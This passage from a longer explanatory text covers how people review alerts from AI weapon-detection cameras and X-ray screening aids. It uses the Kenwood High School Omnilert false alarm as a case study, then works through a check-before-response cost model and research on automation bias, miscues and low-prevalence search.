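The video check failed at Y-12. Reviewers quickly and correctly checked an alert from Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, but armed police still came to the school.

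Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, the same camera software that issued no alert for the gunman's pistol at Antioch High School. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains the intended procedure. When the software flags a possible gun, trained staff in the district's safety department look at the image and either cancel the alert or validate it and notify the police. Principals and some other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only to keep them informed.

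On 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. The school system gives this timeline for the evening:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
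| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarizes the students' account, which comes from a lawsuit they filed in November 2026. In that account, at least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the students. The officers made all four kneel, then handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." None of the responding officers had seen the cancellation, which was by then 17 minutes old.

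Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal had missed the cancellation of the alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that the alert came as a text message with a link to a video. The principal opened the link, watched the clip and paused it to enlarge the picture. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone screen could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after talking to police who had already cleared the grounds.

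Fifteen people received the alert that evening, five from the school system and ten from the police. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) describes having several people follow up on each alert as redundancy, which makes it less likely that a real one goes unread. But each extra recipient can also call the police about an alert that the reviewers have already cancelled. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color when mistaking* reports that the inspector general noticed a related weakness: the school system loses control over the notifications once the police are involved.

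The image was ambiguous enough for people to disagree about it. Omnilert's own staff, who review detections before the district does, had forwarded this one. Three officials then cancelled the alert within two minutes, and eleven minutes later the principal found the image alarming enough to report. According to the inspector general, the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. With an image like this, one group has to make the final decision, and anyone who opens the image later needs to see that decision.

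The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, hold training twice a year and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district retrained its administrators in November. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes going further by logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to verify an alert's status before they send anyone.

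The committee advocates for one party, but its dispatch proposal seems a stronger remedy than training, which relies on a frightened principal remembering the procedure. A dispatcher who had to look up the alert would have found that it had been cancelled, no matter what the principal had overlooked.

False alerts that nobody cancels can also bring police to a school. The AI Incident Database lists another Omnilert alert in the same county, at Parkville High School on 7 November 2025. Students waited in a supervised area while officers searched the building and found no weapon.

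### What the Maryland figures measure

The inspector general also published two figures for the whole system, reported in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police.

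The second figure measures how often a person decided that the police were necessary, not how often the software was wrong about an object. An alert can be worth sending even if nobody ends up calling the police. Some of the forwarded alerts were for replica weapons, and others were for objects that deserved a closer look. These figures are easy to misread as error rates. The lawsuit, for example, cites the investigation for its claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives.

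Neither figure is a false alarm rate, because calculating one requires the number of harmless cases examined, and nobody has defined what counts as a case. It could be a person, an object or a frame of video, and any sensible definition would give an enormous number. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff received thousands of alerts over the two years. If there were 5,000, and these were the 4% of detections that passed the first filter, the software would have flagged about 125,000 objects, or about one every six weeks on each of the 7,000 cameras. A detector can flag objects that rarely on each camera and still send staff almost nothing but false alerts.

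Like the counts from the French trial, the figures also give no hit rate, because nobody counted the misses.

The figures do show how much the human reviewers filter out. If both figures describe the same stream of detections, then of every 10,000 objects that the software flagged, reviewers at the company dismissed 9,600 and the district called the police about fewer than 4. The share that led to a police call resembles a PPV, except that it counts detections that needed the police instead of real threats. It is several times lower than the one in 626 at the invented site. The company's filtering is valuable because without it the school system would have had 25 times as many alerts to review. But the low rate also means that company staff see a real gun extremely rarely, and the CASRA screeners began to overrule correct alarms under that same condition.

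According to the lawsuit, the software assigned a 90% probability to there being a gun at Kenwood. If that is accurate, staff should not treat the number as the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct), which also depends on how often students bring guns to school.

### When to check before responding

The Maryland Center for School Safety says that a person needs to verify every weapon alert, because none of the systems it studied is completely accurate. That is good advice for schools, but a system's inaccuracy alone doesn't justify a check, because checking takes time and the person doing it will sometimes cancel a real alert.

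Whether to check first depends on a comparison. Let q be the PPV, C the cost of a false response, and K the cost of one check. Let f be the chance that the check confirms a false alert, and m the chance that it cancels a real one. Finally, let D be the harm done by responding late to a real threat, and L the harm done by not responding at all. Checking first pays when

(1 − q) × (1 − f) × C > K + q × (1 − m) × D + q × m × L

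The left side is the cost of the false responses that the check prevents. The right side is the total cost of doing the check, delaying the real alerts that pass it, and wrongly cancelling other real alerts.

At the invented site, suppose that a response means sending armed guards, and that a check means stopping the person at the door for a two-minute look through coat and bag. Suppose also that the check wrongly cancels 10% of real alerts and wrongly confirms 2% of false ones. These are guesses, chosen to be fairly unflattering to the check. In a month, the two policies compare as follows:

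| | Respond to every alert | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| False responses | 5,000 | 100 |
| Weapons met with a delayed response | 0 | 7.2 |
| Weapons flagged, then waved through | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hours spent on checks | 0 | 167 |

The check prevents about 4,900 false responses but lets in 0.8 more weapons on average, or roughly 6,100 false responses prevented for each additional weapon let in. The loss is serious, since the share of weapons caught at the door falls from 80% to 72%. A weapon now gets in if either the detector or the person misses it. Someone concerned only with the worst case might therefore reject the check.

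But the left-hand column is unrealistic, because no site will keep sending armed guards to the door 165 times a day. After a week or two, the guards would start walking instead of running, then phone the door to ask whether the alert was real, and eventually ignore most alerts. Without an organized check, each guard would privately decide which alerts to believe, which is much more likely to miss weapons than a two-minute search.

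When alerts are usually right, though, it makes sense to respond at once unless a false response would do great harm. With a PPV of 0.9, like that of the better alarm system in the quality-control experiment, checking ten alerts before responding would prevent one false response and delay nine real ones.

Responding to a false alarm can do great harm when police arrive with guns drawn. Another officer at Kenwood thanked the students for not running away, which the officer said "would have been a real problem". So a school has more reason to check the video before calling the police than a warehouse has before sending a guard with a torch.

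Delay matters only if a faster response could have changed the outcome. At Antioch, even an immediate response to an alert would have come too late to stop the first shots. At Kenwood, the review took up to two minutes, and police arrived six minutes after the principal's report. If the gun had been real, the review would have lengthened a six-minute response by up to a third, which is a serious delay in a shooting. Two minutes may make no difference when a burglar in a fenced yard still has two locked doors to get through.

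A site can reduce the delay by sending guards as soon as the alert arrives and having an operator check the video while they travel. If the operator sees nothing there, the guards turn back. This works well where guards and operators share a radio channel. It is riskier with outside police, because the cancellation might not reach the officers on their way.

The right check also depends on the threat. Video suits alerts about things a camera can see, such as a person at a fence or a drawn gun, and replaying a clip takes seconds. But video can't confirm a knife in a coat pocket, so schools follow up walk-through detector alerts with a search. If the video is inconclusive, the operator should keep the alert open and send someone. At Y-12, an officer saw nobody on the screen and took no further action, even though several alarms had gone off along the same fence.

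Police forces face this problem with burglar alarms, most of which go off because of an owner's mistake or a fault. Some American cities have a policy called verified response, under which police do not respond to an ordinary burglar alarm until someone has confirmed by camera, by sound or in person that a crime is likely. The policy moves the burden of false alarms from the police to the alarm owners, who can reduce their number. It fits the rule above quite well, since false burglar alarms are very common and a delay usually puts property at risk rather than lives. These cities typically make an exception for panic and hold-up alarms, where a person has pressed a button and waiting could get someone hurt.

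### Sending every flagged bag to a search

Screeners in the CASRA experiment could overrule the detector after looking at the X-ray image, and they dismissed about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives. Airports can remove that choice by sending flagged bags straight to a hand search, which CASRA says is the practice in most countries. Some countries let the first screener decide from the image, which reduces the number of searches.

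For every 100 bags with a bare explosive, and every 100 harmless bags, the experiment's figures suggest roughly these results:

| Arrangement | Explosives sent to a search because of an alarm | Harmless bags searched because of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 86% hit rate, screener may overrule | 43 | Few, since screeners clear most of the 20 |
| 86% hit rate, automatic search | 86 | 20 |
| 60% hit rate, automatic search | 60 | 5 |

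The table leaves out explosives that screeners spot without an alarm, so it understates how well all three arrangements perform. It still shows that the detector with the lower hit rate sends more bare explosives to a search than the one with the higher hit rate, provided that nobody can overrule its alarms. A buyer could easily miss this.

CASRA considers searching 20% of bags impractical because each search means opening the bag or swabbing it for traces of explosive, and the queue would back up. In computer simulations, a checkpoint could search 5% of bags without extra staff. In 2021, airports and manufacturers expected the false alarm rates of CT scanners to fall to 5% or lower.

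The false alarm rate determines how many bags pile up, and therefore whether an airport can search every flagged bag, while screeners' trust in the alarms depends on PPV, the share of alarms that are correct. A detector can have a low false alarm rate and still have a low PPV. With explosives in 1% of bags, the detector with a 5% false alarm rate has a PPV of about 0.11, so nine out of ten alarms are false, but only about one bag in 18 needs a search. Screeners who could overrule this detector would probably do so most of the time, even though the airport could manage to search every flagged bag.

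CASRA therefore recommends that, if the PPV is below 0.5, an airport should either send flagged bags to a search automatically or clearly instruct screeners to send all of them. Instructions are cheaper to introduce, but they still rely on a screener who has seen hundreds of false alarms and has a queue waiting, so sending the bags automatically looks safer.

Schools with walk-through detectors do much the same. A student who sets off the detector steps aside, and staff search the student's bag or use a handheld wand before letting the student in. The Maryland Center for School Safety found that each lane needs at least two staff, and that districts consider three or four per entrance ideal, since most entrances need two lanes when students arrive. Alarms that staff could easily handle if spread over a whole day can overwhelm them in the twenty minutes before the first lesson.

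Automatic referral works because a bag search takes little time or effort and people expect it. It would be a poor model for camera software meant to detect drawn guns, because the equivalent would be sending police to every alert. In Baltimore County, that would have meant thousands of police visits to schools in two years, more than 99% of them unnecessary judging by the district's own decisions.

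## How alerts draw attention away from unflagged threats

Sending every flagged bag to a search stops operators from ignoring correct alerts, but it does nothing about threats the detector missed. Someone has to notice those threats without an alert, and working with alerts can make people worse at doing so. An operator who sees no alert may assume that nothing is there and stop searching too soon, which psychologists call an omission error. An operator may also act on a wrong alert, for example by reporting a harmless object that the software has marked, which is a commission error. Both errors can happen in one image if there is a miscue, an alert that marks the wrong place while a real threat lies elsewhere.

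The damage from omission errors depends on how many threats operators would otherwise have found by themselves. Let u be the share of unflagged threats that they find. If they also act on every correct alert, the overall hit rate is

H + (1 − H) × u

Suppose a site's detector flags 80% of threats and its operators find 70% of the rest, so the site finds 94% in total. If the site buys a detector that flags 90%, and the operators trust it so much that they stop searching, the site finds only 90% and is less safe than before. This is a realistic worry, because omission errors occur mainly with detectors that have high hit rates, as Huegli and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper. When misses are rare, operators overlook them more easily. Under alert-only monitoring, operators don't search unflagged footage, so they find none of the threats the detector misses.

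### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching for oneself, even when the aid gives no alert. Complacency is checking an automated system too little. Researchers had usually studied the two separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single theory based on attention. In their account, complacency arises when an operator's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A guard who answers the radio, opens a gate and signs in a visitor may not look at the cameras for ten minutes. Automation bias can affect even an operator with nothing else to do, who looks at the image but relies on the software to decide whether it shows a threat.

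A marked image can also cause a miss in a simpler way, by drawing the operator's eyes to the wrong spot. Misses alone can't distinguish these explanations, but eye movements and search times might help:

| Explanation | Eye movements | Search time | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Few looks at unflagged images | Very short when other work is pressing | Even obvious threats, with fewer misses once the other work stops |
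| Automation bias | The operator may look straight at a threat and dismiss it | Normal or somewhat short | Mainly threats that are hard to judge without help |
| Distraction by a mark | Many looks at the marked spot and few elsewhere | Possibly normal, but spent in the wrong place | Threats elsewhere in a marked image |

These are predictions that follow from the definitions, and real behaviour can fit more than one row. For example, someone who assumes that no alert means no threat may also stop searching before looking at the threat. Some direct evidence for distraction comes from eye-tracking research by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, cited by Huegli and colleagues, in which people mainly inspected the marked areas.

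### Knives in bags with a wrong explosives alarm

In a 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues tested how miscues affect working screeners. They recruited 112 screeners at one international airport and analysed the results of 99, after excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete data. Each screener judged 534 colour X-ray images of cabin bags, with up to 15 seconds per image. The images included 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives, with no more than one weapon in any bag.

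For every screener, the simulated explosives detector put a correct red frame on 48 of the 64 bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and drew 32 wrong frames. The three groups of screeners differed only in where those wrong frames appeared:

| Pattern of errors | On harmless bags | On bags with a gun | On bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

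Screeners in both groups with miscues missed more knives than screeners who had only false alarms, by about 8 percentage points. The effect was weaker for guns, which are larger and easier to recognize. Only the group with both miscues and false alarms found significantly fewer guns than the group with only false alarms.

The 8-point loss probably understates the effect of a miscue on a single bag. The averages appear to cover all 32 knives, and even in the group with only miscues, half the knives were in bags with no frame. If the frames affected only the bags they appeared on, the loss on those bags would be about 16 points.

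That explanation doesn't fit the group that got both kinds of error, which had half as many miscues and did at least as badly. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who got only miscues learned to use them. For that group, a frame around something harmless always meant that a gun or knife was somewhere else in the bag, so it was worth looking again. In the mixed group, a bag with the same frame might contain no weapon. Real checkpoints are closer to the mixed group, and worse, because nearly every wrong alarm there is on a harmless bag, so screeners learn that after a wrong alarm there is usually nothing else to find.

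The groups took about equally long to decide, so those given miscues didn't miss knives simply because they hurried. The miscues may have distracted them into spending that time on the wrong part of the bag, but nobody recorded the screeners' eye movements, so this remains a guess.

### Evidence against complacency

The same experiment is fairly reassuring about how screeners treat explosives alarms. They accepted correct alarms far more often than wrong ones, and they recognized many of the miscues. They found between 90% and 93% of the bombs, depending on the group, while the detector alone flagged 75%. To reach those totals, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 unflagged bombs, and more if they rejected any of the 48 correct alarms.

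Huegli and colleagues conclude that this is evidence against complacency, adding that screeners can't become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct. The evidence shows that these screeners kept searching, but it is a weaker test of complacency as Parasuraman and Manzey describe it. The screeners sat in a quiet room with one task and didn't have to answer a telephone or deal with an impatient passenger.

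Screeners did much worse in an earlier experiment. In 2022, Huegli and colleagues asked 100 screeners to find bombs, guns and knives built into laptops and other electronic devices, again with a detector that flagged 75% of the bombs. The screeners missed 60% of the unflagged bombs when the devices were scanned separately and 82% when they were scanned inside bags. The researchers attributed these misses to over-reliance on the detector.

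The data do not fully support that conclusion. Even with the detector's help, screeners found only about half of the bombs in separately scanned devices, and a group without a detector found even fewer. Much of the 60% could therefore be due to how hard the bombs were to see. No group screened devices inside bags without a detector, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 82% was due to the missing alarm. Each screener also saw only four unflagged bombs.

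The two experiments are easier to reconcile if the difficulty of recognizing a threat matters more than the screener's attitude. Trained screeners can usually recognize a complete bomb in a bag without an alarm. But a laptop's wires and battery disguise a bomb inside it, so the screener has little to rely on except the lack of an alarm. Relying on that is also reasonable most of the time, since nearly all unflagged bags are harmless. The lack of an alarm is probably most harmful for the threats that people need the most help to find.

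In the 2022 experiment, the detector did not affect how well people detected guns and knives. The researchers had put no red frames on the bags that contained these weapons, so no miscues could distract anyone.

### Larger effects in students and volunteers

Miscues did far more harm in an older experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005), which Huegli and colleagues summarize. Students searched grey X-ray images for knives while software marked possible targets. Correct marks helped, especially if the software was reliable, but students missed most of the knives when a mark was in the wrong place.

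The contrast with an 8-point loss among professionals suggests that training protects people, but the experiments differed in other ways. Huegli and colleagues point out that colour makes prohibited items stand out. The students' software was also designed to detect the same thing the students were looking for. A student who sees a mark that supposedly shows a knife has a good reason to stop looking for one, whereas a screener who gets an explosives alarm still has to check for guns and knives.

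Goh's (2005) dissertation on luggage screening, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, compared a green circle around the suspected object with a green border around the whole image. The border warns that something may be there without restricting where people look, so it should not narrow their attention as a circle can. But participants relied on the software more sensibly with the circle, and a more reliable border was hardly better than a less reliable one.

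Goh then removed the aid for a second session. People who had used it did better than people who had never had it, and those who had worked with the more reliable circle gained the most. Eye movements suggested that this was because the circle had led people to look at the targets for longer. So working with alerts doesn't necessarily weaken a person's own skill, at least over two sessions, and can even serve as training if the alerts are usually right.

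The clearest evidence on missing alerts comes from medicine. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) asked volunteers to find cancers digitally added to real breast X-rays. On some images, a red box marked a suspicious area. Participants knew that the box would usually contain the cancer if there was one, but that it could be wrong or absent. In one pair of experiments they looked for a single known cancer, and in another for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. The table gives the share of cancers they missed when 2% of images contained one.

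| Position of the box | One known cancer | Any of eight masses |
|---|---|---|
| Around the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| In the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| No box on the image | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| Separate group that worked without boxes | 10.2% | 20.0% |

When people knew exactly what to look for, they missed more cancers if the software drew no box on the image than if it drew one in the wrong place. They missed a quarter of the cancers in images with no box, while people who had never had the software missed a tenth. The boxes helped people find the cancers they marked, but they marked 60% of the cancers. Another 20% were in images where the box was wrong, and 20% were in images with no box. Participants missed about 11.5% of the cancers overall, so the software gave no net benefit.

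Participants' neglect of unmarked images was understandable, because the experiment was designed so that about 6.4% of images with a box contained a cancer, against 0.5% of images without one. Participants with the software took about 0.67 seconds on average to clear a harmless image with no box, while those without it took 0.93 seconds. The two groups were made up of different people, and the software group saw five times as many images, so practice may explain some of its speed. Still, shorter searches and more misses on unmarked images are what one would expect if participants took the absence of a box as a sign that there was no cancer.

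With eight possible masses, a wrong box was the more harmful error. The software roughly halved the share of cancers missed, to about 10%, but participants who had it reported a mass in about 36% of harmless images, compared with 13% for those without it. For cancerous and benign masses together, the group averages give a d′ of about 1.7 with the software and 2.2 without. The software seems to have made people more willing to report a mass without making them better at telling one from healthy tissue.

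A wrong box also made people who found the cancer less likely to recognize it as cancerous. They identified it correctly 60% of the time, compared with 74% when there was no box. A security operator could similarly see an object and decide it is harmless because the alert is somewhere else.

### Alert wording and format

A box on an image attracts attention even when people are told to ignore it, so software could put a message beside the image instead. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested whether this removes over-reliance.

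In one experiment, 152 untrained participants viewed breast X-rays, of which 30 contained a cancer and 270 were harmless. Software flagged 20 of the cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the harmless images. One group saw the message "Cancer Present" on flagged images and another saw "Cancer Likely", with no message on unflagged images for either group. Two other groups also saw an all-clear on every unflagged image, worded "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

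People still relied on the software too much. Overall, they missed more cancers when it had not flagged them and reported more false ones when it had. Red boxes therefore can't be the only cause of this over-reliance. The gap between flagged and unflagged cancers was larger in the groups that got an all-clear, and those groups also missed more cancers in total. Security software should therefore show no label on a camera view instead of "clear" or "no threat", because a blank space leaves open whether a threat is present.

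The effect of cautious wording is less clear. The gap between flagged and unflagged cancers was smaller when the message said "likely", as one might expect if that word encourages people to check for themselves. But people distinguished cancers from harmless images better when the message said "present". Of the four groups, the one that got "Cancer Present" and no all-clear missed the fewest cancers, with no measurable difference in false alarms.

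People who got "Cancer Likely" with no all-clear missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones, the opposite of what over-reliance would produce. Patterson and Kunar have no explanation for this, and the group that got both "Likely" and "Not Likely" didn't show it. This one result probably accounts for part of the smaller gap for cautious wording, so that gap is a poor basis for choosing a security system's wording.

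Alerts can also show how confident the software is, which could help most with threats that score just under the threshold. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested the idea with simulated subway baggage, 30% of which contained a prohibited item. A yes/no alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe". A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The software classified 70%, 80% or 90% of all images correctly, depending on the group.

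In theory, the graded alarm is much more useful. At 90% reliability, the yes/no version labels 66 of every 100 images "Safe", and 3 of those 66 contain a threat. The graded version puts 2 of those 3 threats among 9 images labelled "Possible safe". An operator could check those 9 again carefully and have a good chance of catching most of the threats the software missed.

In practice, at 90% reliability, people did worse with the graded alarm, reaching a d′ of 1.87 compared with about 2.8 with the yes/no alarm. The software alone scored 2.56, so people using the graded alarm would have done better by simply agreeing with the software. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion when the software was nearly always right. At 70% and 80% reliability, results did not differ significantly between the formats.

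Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable software, but the performance results don't support that part of the advice. The recommendation relies mostly on interviews and on trust ratings that didn't differ significantly at those levels of reliability. The study was also small, with 18 graduate students, six at each level. It began with 21, and the paper explains the exclusion of only one, whose accuracy was lower than the software's. Graded alarms could still work for professionals who have time to learn what each message means.

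A third format in Zhou's study hid every image that the software classified as safe, as alert-only monitoring does. At 90% reliability, students rated this format higher than the other two on every measure of trust, although only the difference in perceived reliability was statistically significant. Yet it hid 3 of every 30 threats. People may be most comfortable leaving the search to software when it is good enough that they would rarely notice a miss. Zhou didn't compare detection under this format with the other two, because students couldn't respond to images they never saw.

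### From still images to live video

None of these experiments used live video, so applying their findings to a control room requires care. The safest finding to apply is that people search less well where an alert system has indicated, either explicitly or by not raising an alert, that there is nothing to find. This effect appears with both boxes and written messages, though its size varies widely.

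Studies of untrained participants probably overstate the effect of miscues. But experts are susceptible too. Professional screeners also missed knives, and Patterson and Kunar cite evidence that radiologists come to rely too much on marks. There is less evidence on experts than there may seem to be, however, because Huegli and colleagues describe the people in the 2017 mammogram study as radiologists, when they were volunteers who had learned to recognize the masses for the experiment.

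High prevalence probably has the opposite effect, making the experiments look too reassuring. When volunteers searched for a single known cancer, they missed 25.8% of the cancers with no box if 2% of images contained a cancer, but only 1.7% if half did. When there were eight possible masses, prevalence made no clear difference for people using the software. Huegli and colleagues, whose images contained a threat 24% of the time, expect miscues to do more harm at real checkpoints. Threats are far rarer at guarded sites than in any of these studies, and an operator there may go years without seeing an intruder that the sensors missed.

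A screener viewing a still image of a bag can look at a wrong mark first and still have ten seconds to search the rest, but on live video a person may have walked out of view by then. Movement can help, since someone climbing a fence is easier to notice than a knife among cables. But a control room has many views, so an alert can draw an operator away from whole cameras as well as from the rest of one picture. Operators usually have other duties too, and Parasuraman and Manzey expect complacency under that condition.

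If a single operator handles all 165 of the invented site's daily false alerts and spends two minutes looking at the camera for each, the checks take five and a half hours, or 23% of the day. A brief event on another camera then has about a 23% chance of happening during a check. This average understates the problem for a building where most people arrive in the morning. If half the alerts come in the first two hours, checking them takes two and three quarter hours, so the operator has no time to watch anything else while the most people are coming in.

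## How well people detect threats in raw footage

Experiments give only limited support for the idea that someone watching the footage, with no alerts to answer, would catch what the software misses. People are good at noticing a conspicuous incident on a screen they are already watching, but they do much worse when the threat is brief, rare or happening beside something more interesting.

### Missing what is in plain view

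People who are concentrating on one thing often fail to notice another, even when it is clearly visible, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) tested this with simulated security video in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* Their 171 participants were 84 infantry soldiers who regularly monitored cameras on duty and 87 students and university staff who never had. Each participant watched one screen showing an alleyway and described anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague on the ground.

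Near the end of the clip, four people met in the alley. They pushed each other, two of them appeared to buy drugs from a third, and the fourth stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman was visible in the background for nine seconds. In one version, she put a parcel on the ground, looked straight into the camera and left. In the other, she was dressed as a pirate, with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder.

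In one study, 171 people watched footage of a woman who either had a parcel or was dressed as a pirate. They had not been told to look for her, and 66% missed her. The miss rate was 55% with the parcel, which was relevant to security, and 79% with the pirate costume. Another 20 people were told what to look for and all found her, so the picture was clear enough.

| Group | Missed the parcel | Missed the pirate |
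|---|---|---|
| Soldiers with monitoring experience | 61% | 76% |
| Civilians without it | 50% | 81% |
| Clip of about 2 minutes | 58% | 72% |
| Clip of about 43 minutes | 52% | 85% |

Neither experience nor the length of the clip made a statistically significant difference. Each percentage comes from only 41 to 44 people, which may be too few to detect a moderate effect. The soldiers also monitored cameras for only about four to eight hours a month, so full-time operators might do better. But expertise doesn't seem to prevent such mistakes very well in other fields. Näsholm and colleagues cite an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla. Guards make this kind of mistake at work too, as the officer at Y-12 did by missing the trespassers on screen.

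The 66% comes from a strictly scored questionnaire. Some participants noticed somebody but described her wrongly, in one case as a man with a saxophone, and the researchers counted them as having missed her. If any mention of a figure in the background counts as noticing her, the share who missed her falls to 39% overall and 24% for the parcel.

What participants said while watching is more relevant to security, because a guard can act only on what the operator reports at the time. In the recordings, 70% failed to report the woman with the parcel accurately, and 54% didn't mention anyone in the background. Some may have noticed her but been too busy describing the drug deal to mention her.

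Nearly everyone who watched these recordings reported at least part of the main incident, which was a fight, a deal or a theft. The researchers recruited 176 people and excluded only five for saying nothing about it. Even those who had first watched an almost empty alley for 42 minutes nearly all noticed the main incident, but viewers missed a second event in the same picture. A staged argument could therefore distract viewers from someone leaving a parcel nearby.

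### Rare threats

People also miss more targets simply because targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage-screening task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), which Näsholm and colleagues summarize, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

There are two main explanations, and both could be true. People may give up sooner, before they have looked at the weapon, because most searches find nothing. They may also raise their threshold for calling an object a threat, so that they look straight at a weapon and decide it is probably an umbrella.

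A higher threshold should also reduce false alarms. Suppose the people in the 2005 experiment had a false alarm rate of 5% when half the images contained a target. If their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same while their misses rose from 7% to 30%, their false alarm rate would have fallen to about 0.5%.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 1–30% of images had a target and one in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, people moved their threshold towards answering "nothing there" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their sensitivity changed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Professional searchers showed no reliable difference from novices.

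These results are more direct evidence that people raise their threshold for reporting a threat than that they stop searching early. Stopping early should reduce sensitivity somewhat, because the person examines less of the image. The results also suggest that people can still recognize rare threats. In principle, they could find more of them by lowering the threshold again, but they would also raise more false alarms.

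The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues found roughly 140 qualifying comparisons, but fewer than half had enough data to analyse. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of images, and few went below 1%, so these results are a poor basis for predicting the miss rate at a site that has one intruder a year.

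The shift was also larger in experiments in which people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that they were right to report nothing. Operators rarely get such feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for them. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looked for road hazards in moving scenes, a task closer to watching video than searching still images is. The low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. But an operator who zooms in on a suspicious figure and finds a cleaner also gets a kind of feedback, and like the laboratory feedback, it encourages reporting nothing.

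Separate evidence suggests that people miss rare targets partly because they stop searching too early. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students searched for a letter T among 24 similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of displays. Students who spent longer on the displays without a T were far more accurate (correlation 0.79). Five measures, including visual memory, attention and how well the students searched when half the displays had a T, together accounted for more than half of the variation in accuracy. A site could therefore improve detection more by choosing its watchers carefully than by telling all of them to concentrate.

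Making people slow down is less promising. Peltier and Becker report that Wolfe and his colleagues tried forcing slower answers and having two people search together, but neither improved the detection of rare targets. Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay did reduce the shift, so the evidence is mixed. Perhaps a person who has already decided that an image is harmless can wait out the delay without searching further.

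### Hours on watch

The longer people watch, the less likely they are to notice rare events, or the slower they are to notice them. This is called the vigilance decrement. *See no evil*, a review of camera monitoring by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, reports laboratory tasks in which performance fell within 10 or 12 minutes.

The 43-minute clip in the alleyway experiment produced no such decline. Näsholm and colleagues suggest that participants relaxed during the empty footage and concentrated again once people started fighting. That seems plausible, and would make the clip a poor test of how well people notice something subtle after a long wait. Each participant also had only one unexpected event to detect, so the experiment couldn't measure how detection changed from minute to minute.

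It was also far shorter than a working day. Hodgetts and colleagues describe one shift pattern of four 12-hour day shifts, two days off and four 12-hour night shifts. People work least efficiently between about 1 and 7 a.m. At one British campus, staff monitored 11 cameras around the clock for three weeks without detecting any incidents. Operators there and elsewhere read newspapers or did crosswords to get through the shift.

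There is little data on how many threats operators miss as the hours pass. Näsholm and colleagues describe research on human performance in camera monitoring as scarce. The studies of working control rooms that Hodgetts and colleagues draw on relied on observation and interviews, and they give good figures for shifts and workloads but not for how detection rates change from hour to hour.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. If watching uses up a limited mental resource, operators need rest. If people remain able to watch but stop making the effort, a more varied job might help as much as rest. Another theory is that constant repetition weakens the goal of watching, in which case a short interruption could restore it. But even a 20-second phone call takes the operator's eyes off the screens, and the operator then has to work out what has changed.

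### More cameras than one person can watch

So far the operator has had only one picture to watch, which is unusual. The studies that Hodgetts and colleagues review include control rooms where one person monitored up to 50 screens, and others where one operator was responsible for as many as 175 cameras. In experiments, performance already declines when people watch four scenes at once.

Suppose an operator looks at each camera for five seconds in a fixed order and sees only that camera's picture during that time. The table gives the chance that the operator sees at least part of an event while it is happening.

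| Cameras | Time for one round | Event lasting 9 seconds | Event lasting 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 seconds | 70% | 100% |
| 16 | 80 seconds | 18% | 100% |
| 50 | About 4 minutes | 6% | 50% |
| 175 | About 15 minutes | 2% | 14% |

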